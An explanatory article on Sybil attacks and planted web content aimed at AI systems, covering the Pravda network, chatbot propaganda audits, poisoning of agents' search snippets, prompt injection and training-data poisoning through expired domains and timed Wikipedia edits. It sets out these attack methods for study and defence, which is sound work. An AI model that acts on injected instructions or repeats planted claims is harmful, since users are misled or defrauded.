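# Sybil attacks and manipulated online content as a threat to AI agents

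## Fake identities and the paths by which online text reaches AI systems

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many independent participants to gain influence over a system that counts or trusts them. Computer scientists first described the attack in computer networks, but it works wherever a system treats numbers as a sign of agreement, such as in online polls and product ratings. AI systems have also become targets. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text that developers collect from the open web. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a search engine, also reads the web while it works. Someone who controls many accounts or websites can place text where both will pick it up and make one person's claim look like the view of many.

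### One actor, many names

A Sybil attack is the forging of multiple identities. The term, suggested by Brian Zill, dates from 2002, when Microsoft researcher Douceur described the problem for peer-to-peer systems in *The Sybil Attack*. In these systems, ordinary computers share the work without a central server, and several machines hold the same file so that no single faulty or hostile machine can destroy it. Douceur pointed out that this protects the file only if the machines really are different. He distinguished the entity, which is the actual participant, from the identity, which is the name under which it appears to others. A user who stores copies with five identities may have given all five to one entity.

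Suppose five honest customers have each given a restaurant two stars on a review site. The owner then opens twenty accounts and posts a five-star review from each, varying the writing style. The average rating rises from 2 to 4.4, and four fifths of the apparent customers are the owner. Each review can look genuine on its own, because the deception is in how many accounts one person controls.

Douceur's main result is that nobody can rule out one entity posing as several without a central authority that vouches for a one-to-one match between entities and identities. Without that authority, two strangers can prove they are separate only by performing, at the same time, a task too large for either of them alone. A computer might ask each newcomer to store a large block of random data, reply within a short interval, or solve a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing. Suppose a review site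 sets a puzzle that a cheap phone can just solve in the time allowed. Someone with a machine twenty times as powerful can solve twenty puzzles in that time and open twenty accounts. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present ρ identities. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at once. If newcomers take it one after another, the same machine can solve puzzle after puzzle and open any number of false accounts.

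Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not help much. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker with *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. If honest members check identities at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different name to each group of *q* members. With 300 members and a threshold of three, the attacker would gain 100 accepted identities. Preventing all these attacks would require every participant to have nearly the same resources, all participants to check all identities simultaneously, and the required number of vouchers to exceed the number of failures in the whole system. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

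Despite this result, tests of resources can still make false identities harder to create, and a system that tolerates some failures can withstand a few of them. A central authority can be hard to establish. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method by which a certifier could ensure that each entity holds exactly one identity, and that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check. Many systems also rely on an authority without acknowledging it. Douceur's example is a storage network that derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address, and so depended on the body that allocates addresses. On the web, a registry guarantees that each domain name has one holder but doesn't stop that holder from buying a hundred others. Personhood credentials are an attempt to fill this gap by proving that an account belongs to a distinct human without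 revealing which one.

For a reader, the harm comes from miscounted evidence more than from false names as such. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, restates the attack in those terms. Let Θ be what the reader wants to know (is the food good?), R the reports already in hand, and Z one more report. Z is an "epistemic Sybil" when

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

that is, when Z carries no information about Θ beyond what R already carries. The owner's twentieth review fits, since it rests on nothing that the first nineteen did not. So can perfectly honest repetition. Three analysts who predict that a firm will default, all on the strength of one credit-rating report, have deceived nobody, yet anyone who counts them as three independent witnesses makes much the same mistake as the diner.

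An AI system that reads the web is in a weaker position than Douceur's computers. It doesn't test newcomers with a puzzle or keep a list of accepted identities, and the text it receives often carries no reliable sign of who wrote it. It also can't rely on an authority to verify identities. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes open environments as those where agents work through public infrastructure with no central governing authority, which is the case Douceur found hard.

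### From a web page into a trained model

Training begins with crawlers, programs that automatically fetch and save web pages. Many developers start from the public archive of the nonprofit Common Crawl. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, fetched between 7 and 20 August; 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three large open training collections. AI companies also run their own crawlers, whose scope and filtering may differ. If the restaurant's review page is public and does not block crawlers, the owner's twenty reviews can enter the archive.

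A saved page is full of code, menus and advertising, so the next step, text extraction, removes these to leave the main text. The text that can be extracted depends on how the page delivers its content. Graf and colleagues found that readers' comments are generally in the page's own code and can be extracted, whereas scripts load automated advertisements afterwards, so the archive contains no advertising text from them.

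Developers then filter the text, dropping duplicates, pages in the wrong language, addresses on blocklists, and text that looks repetitive or badly written. The dataset in *CuraWeb* (2026), which draws on twelve years of Common Crawl, began with 184.9 billion documents. Removing exact duplicates left 41.4 billion, and blocklists of spam and adult sites cut that to 39.1 billion. Exact deduplication compares fingerprints of whole documents, so a copy with a single altered word counts as new. Stricter methods also catch near copies, but not praise that the owner words differently on each of twenty sites.

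The remaining filters do not check facts either. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran deliberately faulty text and code through public filtering pipelines and concluded that the pipelines keep documents for their format without checking whether the content is correct. Most attempts to plant text still fail. Graf and colleagues estimate that there is about a 0.13% chance that a page drawn at random from the crawl accepts comments and that a comment planted there reaches the training set.

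In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each fragment of the surviving text from the fragments before it. Each error leads to small changes in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A large model has billions of them. The weights do not store pages labeled with their addresses and authors. A claim that recurs in many documents repeatedly shifts the weights in the same direction, whether those documents were written by one person or twenty.

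Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, typically with example conversations and further rounds of feedback. It can weaken what the model learned in pretraining. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival in the pretraining data of small models, then trained those models further on conversations without planted text. The preference shrank, and the larger models kept proportionally less of it. Their largest model had only 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and it is not yet known whether the trend continues in models as large as those.

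### From a web page into an agent's answer

The other path is retrieval, which does not change the model's weights. The system fetches documents or search results and adds them to the model's input before it answers, so the model may draw on text that was not in its training data.

An AI agent may change the user's question before sending it to a search engine. A deep-research agent, which runs many searches and writes a cited report from the results, breaks the question into its own queries, which an outsider cannot know in advance. The search engine returns links with short snippets of text. Some agents work from the snippets, while others open the pages and read them in full. The agent then selects passages and writes its answer from them.

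Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, followed planted text through all of these steps. In one run, they asked Co-STORM, an open research agent, for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin. Before the search results reached the agent, they added twelve words praising a nonexistent restaurant to the snippet for one Reddit thread, leaving the thread itself unchanged. The agent's report recommended the invented restaurant alongside real ones and cited the Reddit thread as its source.

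OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training data and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search. According to its documentation, if a site allows both, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes. A third program, ChatGPT-User, may open a page when a user asks a question.

### Delay, persistence and correction

Planted text usually takes months to reach an AI system through training. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model, gives October 2025 as the cut-off for the model's Common Crawl data and appeared in April 2026, about six months later. Through retrieval, planted text can reach an agent as soon as a search engine picks up the change, or immediately if the agent opens the live page. As a rough guide, OpenAI's search takes about 24 hours to reflect a change to a site's robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may fetch.

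The paths also differ in what happens after someone spots the fraud. If the review site deletes the twenty reviews, an agent that opens the page the next day will not find them, though stale snippets may linger in search results for a while. An agent with long-term memory may also have stored the claim on an earlier visit. Deletion has much less effect on the training path. *CuraWeb* uses snapshots from 2013 to 2024, so a comment that a crawler saved in 2014 can still be in a training set today even if a moderator removed it a week later. Removing the comment also does not change models that have already learned from it.

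An operator who distrusts a source can also block it at retrieval, starting with the next query. However, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that blocking all user-generated content, meaning material the public can post or edit, stopped their attack but made the agents' reports worse. Once a model has trained on a page, its developer has no equivalent way to block it. The developer can keep the page out of the next model's training data and, if somebody notices a false belief, can try to train the current model out of it. Graf and colleagues warn that removing the effect completely may require retraining from scratch. None of these measures reverses actions an agent has already taken because of a false claim, such as sending a payment.

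### False claims and hidden commands

An attacker can also subvert an agent by placing instructions in text it will read, such as a line on a web page telling it to ignore its task and transfer money. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model treats the line as if it came from its user. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from attacks that contain no instructions and work only by misinforming the agent.

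In one of Schlichtkrull's examples, an agent is looking for a cheap flight. If a page offers tickets for £100 and includes an instruction to ignore cheaper competitors, a well-built agent should disregard the instruction. Another page might offer tickets at the same price with a promise to refund 90% after three days, which is only information, not a command. The agent should take this offer if the promise is true, but it may also take it if the promise is a lie, and every step of its reasoning will still look sound.

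Developers can train a model to recognise retrieved documents that contain extra instructions, but false claims are harder to recognise because true and false statements generally look alike on the surface. Schlichtkrull tested nineteen models on sixty invented scenarios in which an agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. Without further help, the most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4, included 61.7% of the documents, and the least cautious included 98.3%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they saw each document in isolation and could not search for other sources. The test still shows that an attacker can get misleading content into an agent's summary without giving the agent instructions.

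An attacker can use both planted claims and injected commands. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners publish for language models to read, in its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few. The subject here is planted claims, and injected commands matter only where they support those claims.

### When a single page is enough

A Sybil attack uses multiple fake identities, so a false page published by one author under one name doesn't qualify, though the distinction is not always clear in practice. Google DeepMind researchers sort hostile web content into six categories of "AI agent traps", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026) summarizes the classification and places Sybil attacks among the "systemic" traps, which cause many agents to fail together. Its example of a systemic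 trap is a single fabricated financial report that triggers a simultaneous sell-off by automated traders.

One document can do this because AI systems retrieve and repeat it many times. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that, on many topics, differently worded questions led research agents to the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all eleven questions in a group about product comparisons. A user who asks several times, or consults several agents, may take the matching answers for independent confirmation. Bara describes the same problem within a single system, when a coordinating program sends one source to several agents and then adds up their reports. The evidence then has the same defect as the twenty reviews, although the attacker wrote only one document. Operators with more resources still publish across many sites,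 as the pro-Russian Pravda network does. But Google's AI search summaries once recommended glue as an ingredient of pizza sauce on the basis of a single eleven-year-old joke on Reddit.

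## Campaigns observed so far and what chatbots repeated

The most closely studied campaign is the Pravda network, a set of websites that copy pro-Kremlin material and publish it in dozens of languages. Several groups believe its operators want AI systems to repeat that material. Audits since March 2025 have put the share of chatbot answers that repeat Russian propaganda anywhere from 5% to 71%, and much of that gap comes from the auditors' choice of questions. Marketers, fraudsters and pranksters also plant text for AI systems, but researchers have measured the effects of their efforts much less.

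### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, whose name is Russian for "truth", has no connection with Pravda.ru. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified the network in February 2024. It found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the network. TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, previously worked for a company that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites. Viginum's finding doesn't show who, if anyone, directs TigerWeb.

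The sites publish no reporting of their own. Software copies articles from state media such as RT and TASS and posts from pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram, then translates them. The translations are careless. American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by a US nonprofit, reproduces a Chinese article that spells the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", a typical slip when a machine translates from Russian. A single article can appear on dozens of sites whose names suggest a local or specialist publisher, such as Denmark.news-pravda.com, NATO.news-pravda.com and Trump.news-pravda.com. These three sites share a domain, so anyone who looks can connect them, unlike the restaurant owner's twenty accounts. But the network keeps adding domains and republishes stories that are also available from their original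 sources.

Counts of the sites differ. NewsGuard put the total at about 150 in March 2025, including some 70 that targeted Europe, 30 that targeted countries elsewhere, and about 40 Russian-language sites named after places in Ukraine, such as News-Kiev.ru. The American Sunlight Project counted 97 sites across 182 domains and subdomains, and treated the "News.ru" sites as a separate branch of a larger operation called Portal Kombat. That may also be why NewsGuard dates the network to April 2022 and the American Sunlight Project to February 2023. The network has kept growing. NewsGuard listed 49 target countries, and by October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put the number above 80. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, found that the English-language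 site went from 37 articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later.

The figure most often quoted about the network, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an extrapolation. The American Sunlight Project's researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in a 48-hour period in January or early February 2025. They scaled the average, 213 articles per site, up to the whole network and then to a full year. NewsGuard and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) both reported the result as the network's output in 2024.

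The estimate could be too high or too low. One Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the same method gives about two million a year. But the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together, which is why the researchers think their total is too low. The American Sunlight Project announced the figure as "at least 3 million". These totals include copies of the same story, so the number of distinct stories must be smaller.

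Few people read the network's sites. The web analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that the network's NATO site had about 1,000 visitors a month, while RT's main site had 14.4 million. The US site received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The pages have no search function, photographs overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails.

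### What the operators want

The American Sunlight Project inferred from this neglect of human readers that the sites were probably meant for machines. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that language models will reproduce it. It also noted that the network's operators try to raise its pages in search results, and that the network appeared a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

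No single piece of this evidence is strong. Search optimisation attracts people as well as programs, and a cheap automated site may be poorly designed because nobody was paid to improve it. The argument from timing depends on the American Sunlight Project's date, since a network that began in April 2022 would predate ChatGPT. The same report gives two other possible motives. The operators may want to saturate the web so that news sites and encyclopedias pick up their stories, or they may want people to meet a claim in several places, because repetition makes claims more believable. The researchers think all three motives could be at work together.

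John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, has made the most direct statement of intent. At a round table there on 27 January 2025, he said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He complained that existing models had learned from Western media and said they needed training from the Russian perspective. The Pravda network has republished stories that Dougan spread, but NewsGuard does not describe him as one of its operators, so his remarks are weak evidence of what TigerWeb intends.

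Later accounts state the network's purpose more confidently than the first. The American Sunlight Project wrote that the network "appears" to be set up to flood language models. Eight days later, NewsGuard said it had confirmed the strategy, and DFRLab calls the intention almost certain. DFRLab adds one observation, that the English-language site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, but ordinary publishers do that too. The case is still circumstantial, a reasonable inference from how the sites look and behave that no document or admission from the people who run them has confirmed.

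People who run influence campaigns have budgets to justify and gain if Western researchers describe their work as a success, which is also a reason to discount their boasts.

### Two audits in the spring of 2025

NewsGuard's report was also the first attempt to measure how much chatbots rely on the network. Its analysts tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, on 15 false stories that the network had spread. They used three types of prompt for each story. In the "innocent" prompt, they asked neutrally whether the story was true. In the "leading" prompt, they asked for details as if it were true. In the "malign" prompt, they tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around its safeguards.

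This produced 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of them, refuted it in 48.22%, and declined or failed to answer in the rest. In 56 answers, about one in eight, they linked to a Pravda article containing the falsehood. When asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots accepted that he had, although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

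Another question was about a staged video of Ukrainian soldiers who appeared to burn an effigy of Trump. Four chatbots treated the event as real, and one of them cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its results on 6 March, and new text takes months to reach a model through training, so that chatbot must have found the article by searching the web. The full report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, also describes how propaganda in training data might shift a model's output, but the audit did not test that.

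The 33% figure is weak evidence of how often a person with an ordinary question about Ukraine would receive propaganda. Every question concerned a story that the network was already known to have published, and two thirds of the prompts either assumed the story was true or sought misinformation. NewsGuard did not give separate rates for the three kinds of prompt or name the chatbots that did worst. It also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a general caution. The results had no baseline for comparison. State media and influencers had usually published the same stories first, so the chatbots might have repeated some of them even if the Pravda network had never existed.

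*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, repeated part of the exercise on 22 April 2025 and found much less cause for concern. The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 prompts in English. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three covered broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five asked about details so obscure that nobody had refuted them. Because chatbots often answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers ran each prompt in eight separate sessions per chatbot, four from Manchester and four from Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

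The chatbots supported the false claim in 21 answers, or 5%. Gemini did so most often, in 13.5% of its answers, and was also the least consistent between sessions. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%, nearly all from Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the link to support the claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest treated the Pravda article as one of several conflicting reports, which is a milder failure but still gives the site undeserved credibility.

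This study was also small. It covered four chatbots on one day, and a single awkward question accounts for almost 8% of the answers. The two teams also scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues checked whether the chatbot confirmed the claim, and they criticise NewsGuard for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, so the choice of questions cannot explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. The scoring, the selection of chatbots and the weeks between the tests may all have contributed.

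### Grooming or data voids

In the Harvard study, 14 of the 34 citations of Pravda came from NewsGuard's questions, 20 from the obscure ones, and none from the three widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its pages would turn up across all kinds of questions. Instead, they appeared only in answers to questions on which there was little else to find.

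The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the search results. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for search engines, and it also applies to chatbots that use them. If the researchers are right, a person will see Kremlin disinformation only when they ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. The remedy would be better reporting on neglected subjects. The researchers also warn that exaggerating the power of foreign manipulators can reduce trust in reliable news.

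This is a good argument against the idea that Pravda has changed what chatbots say about the war in general, but a less persuasive one against grooming. A planted page competes with every other page on the same subject, so chatbots would probably repeat it first where it has the fewest competitors. Finding Pravda only in data voids is therefore consistent with grooming too. The researchers accept that a campaign could target voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material regardless of whether Western media have covered the subject. Even without targeting voids, though, a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many of them.

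A false story can also create a data void, because newspapers do not normally report that something has failed to happen. An invented event may therefore have no competing coverage until a fact-checker notices it. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media said Russia had captured. GDI says this had not happened and that no mainstream outlet had covered it. When researchers asked Mistral Large whether Russia had taken Volnoye, one of its answers was a plain yes.

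Lawfare, an outlet that covers law and national security, describes some chatbot errors as unintended effects of stories that have passed through many fringe sites, such as those of the Russian operation Storm-1516, and others as the result of deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. A user who reads a false answer cannot tell which caused it. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because more journalism helps with a neglected subject but cannot keep up with events that propagandists invent every day.

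Neither audit provides much evidence about what the models learned in training. A link to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot retrieved the page, but a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. Finding no links across a wide range of questions is therefore only weak evidence that the training data are free of Pravda content. So far the dispute has mostly concerned search results, even though the word "grooming" suggests a lasting change in the model.

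### How the question changes the answer

The clearest evidence that a question's wording affects a chatbot's answer comes from *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD investigation that put questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. The questions covered five topics, each with a neutral, a biased and a malicious version. On refugees, the neutral question asked how European states support Ukrainians, the biased one asked whether refugees were taking resources away from their hosts, and the malicious one requested sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks.

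About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source that ISD attributes to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited such sources almost three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones, the largest increase among the chatbots, while Grok's citations hardly changed. The subject of the question mattered more than its language, which had little effect. Nearly a quarter of the answers about Ukrainian military recruitment cited these sources, but far fewer of those about refugees did.

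Only two links in the study by Maristany de las Casas led to the Pravda network. Most of the Russian material the chatbots cited came from sources such as RT and Sputnik, which publish under their own names and need no false identities. Some of it had been reposted by other sites. In three languages, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes and listed it beside verified sources. The study's 18% figure is based on citations, and a chatbot may cite RT to report what Moscow claims, so the figure does not measure how often chatbots repeated falsehoods.

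GDI's brief, published in October 2026, used even harder questions, all on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if it names the source and adds a warning. Claude's reply about the capture of Volnoye, for example, cited Russia's defence ministry as the source and said that it had found no independent confirmation, much as a careful journalist would. Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated and Mistral 20%. If we count only claims presented as true, the rates are lower but still high, at about 20% of all answers for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

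Mistral's answers were also inconsistent. When asked about Volnoye eight times, it gave four kinds of answer: that there was no evidence, the claim with a warning, the claim without a warning, and the claim stated as fact. An audit that asked only once could have recorded any of the four.

GDI proposes a list of excluded sites as a partial remedy and tested one on Claude. Answers that drew on the listed sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number of answers agreeing with the false claim barely changed (10 against 13), and the difference is too small to interpret. The result is consistent with NewsGuard's warning that the same stories remain available elsewhere.

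*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports the largest audit so far, which put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. A system wrote the questions automatically, basing some on Kremlin propaganda and others on ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for the news-based questions. When the models did present the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time. They sometimes cited Pravda sites, but cited reliable news sources far more often.

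Greene and Shapiro, both at Princeton, attribute the higher rates in earlier work mainly to its small scale. That can only be part of the explanation, because a small sample makes a rate less certain but does not by itself raise it. A sample full of obscure or loaded questions does raise it. Their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), also faults earlier audits for opaque ways of choosing questions. Their own average has the opposite weakness. If a few hundred of the 6,000 questions fell into data voids, chatbots could fail badly on those without changing the average much, so GDI's 70% and Greene and Shapiro's figure of under 10% can both be right.

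Other tests in 2026 fall between these two. Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is a propaganda organisation founded by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. In one case Mistral confirmed a claim that Ukrainian officials were running a large cryptocurrency mining operation at state power stations, and cited the foundation as its source.

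| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 stories from the Pravda network, each in innocent, leading and malign versions | False story repeated, even with a general caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, from widely debunked claims to obscure ones | False claim confirmed | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five topics about the war, each in three versions | Russian state-attributed source cited | 11% neutral, 18% biased, 24% malicious |
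| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | Claim supported or amplified | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Claim repeated, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Answer agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

No two rows measure the same thing, so these figures are not evidence that chatbots improved during 2025 and then became much worse in October 2026.

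NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots against search engines, which readers might otherwise use, on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. People who never open a chatbot still see those summaries, so audits limited to chatbots may miss a weaker product with a very large audience.

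Reporters Without Borders examined whether chatbots undermine the EU's ban on Russian state outlets. It found that most of them give users access to the content of sanctioned outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). That is a failure to enforce a legal restriction, and it can happen without anyone deceiving the chatbot.

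### Sellers, fraudsters and pranksters

Companies, like propagandists, have reasons to plant text. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing or placing content so that AI systems will retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but it becomes a Sybil attack when a company poses as several satisfied customers.

Reddit is an obvious place to plant manipulated content, because a recommendation there looks like the view of an ordinary user. Karin Du Chenne of the consultancy Kantar says in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that the site has an above-average influence on GEO because it is a community platform. Kantar advises brands, so it has an interest in clients taking the subject seriously. But the Cornell Tech researchers had nothing to sell, and their experiment with the invented Mexican restaurant also suggests that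 Reddit is influential.

In February 2026 the BBC's Thomas Germain published a page on his own website declaring himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a championship that did not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. One page under his own name was enough because nobody else had written about the subject. He had created a data void like Volnoye, but with nothing at stake.

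The same weakness is more serious when the invented fact is a telephone number. The "Dark Sourcery" report describes false customer-support numbers planted where AI systems will find them. A customer who asks a chatbot how to reach a company may then call a fraudster and be ready to hand over account details because they made the call themselves. A false number looks like a real one, so the chatbot cannot detect it by reading the page carefully and would have to check it against the company's own site.

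Cloned shops exploit shoppers similarly, by copying a real brand's website and taking orders in its name. Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, tested AI answers about 151 brands and reported risky-answer rates of 15%, 8% and 4%. Podqi has a commercial interest in high figures, and a risky answer does not necessarily lead to fraud. Even the lowest rate would be troubling for a shopping agent that pays without asking its user, because the user would have no chance to notice a strange web address before the purchase.

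Some people plant falsehoods to damage AI systems and do not care whether anyone believes them. The Reddit group r/poison, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. It describes itself as a forum on data poisoning and AI companies' collection of online text. AdNews reports that such groups once caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The groups write their falsehoods as first-person stories, the kind of human testimony that AI developers value.

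A follower count does not measure how many people post, and one wrong summary is only anecdotal evidence. The group also fits the definition of a Sybil attack poorly, since its members may well be thousands of separate people. But if an AI system counts the accounts making the same claim, real people who agree to tell the same lie look much like one person with many accounts. Proof that each account belongs to a different person would not stop them. The damage may also reach people who have no part in the quarrel, a risk that TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes as collateral damage.

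### Swarms of AI accounts

All these campaigns are simple by the standards of current AI. The Pravda network posts near-identical copies on sites with similar names, and r/poison organises in public. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a 2026 paper in *Science* by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues, describes what could replace them. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

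Each of these features would weaken a clue that investigators now use. An account with years of consistent history does not look newly made. Investigators can find Pravda's copies by searching for duplicate text, but that search would miss posts with varied wording. A group that works across platforms leaves each company with only part of the evidence. The wages of people who write as many different characters have always limited such operations, and a swarm would remove that cost. The restaurant owner from the earlier example had to think of twenty ways to praise the food, while a swarm could do that for every restaurant in a city and reply to the diners who disagreed.

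The *Science* paper focuses mainly on human readers, but it also warns that text from swarms could end up in the training data of later models. As of October 2026, there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale.

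## How planted text enters training data

Audits of chatbots' answers reveal little about what the models learned in training. Researchers have therefore studied separately whether an outsider can put text on a web page, whether a crawler saves it, and whether it survives extraction and filtering. They have good evidence that some planted text reaches training data, but they know much less about how much does. They have linked a particular text to a particular model in only a few cases.

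### Expired addresses and timed edits

Data poisoning means adding material to training data or to a retrieval source to change a model's output. Most early research on it assumed that the attacker could alter the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways an outsider could do so.

One attack affects large collections of images. Such a dataset is often a list of web addresses with captions, and each new user downloads the pictures from those addresses. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it can put a different picture at the old address. In 2023, $60 was enough to gain control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 pictures. Researchers bought some expired domains, returned an error to every request for a picture, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then swapped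 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

An attacker can plant text in training data by editing Wikipedia just before it is copied. Wikipedia publishes a complete copy of itself twice a month, and developers train on these copies. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a copy made before they do keeps it permanently. The copying process went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach each one. From 18 months of edit records, they estimated that a well-timed attacker could have got false text into 6.5% of English articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest rate was 25.3%. These estimates ignore Wikipedia's limits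 on rapid editing and its bans on suspicious IP addresses, so an actual attacker would probably have poisoned fewer articles.

Both were demonstrations. The researchers did not edit Wikipedia or poison any public dataset, and they looked for signs that someone else had bought domains for this purpose but found none. The maintainers of six image datasets have since published a digital fingerprint for each picture, so that a downloader can reject any that has changed. This check also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of 2.9 million pictures from one 2018 dataset still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

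For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day to include volunteers' corrections. They warned that random order would help less against someone who used Sybil accounts to restore a false edit each time a volunteer removed it.

Later work studied ordinary websites. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues did not test whether poisoned text survives extraction and filtering, which discard most of what a crawler collects.

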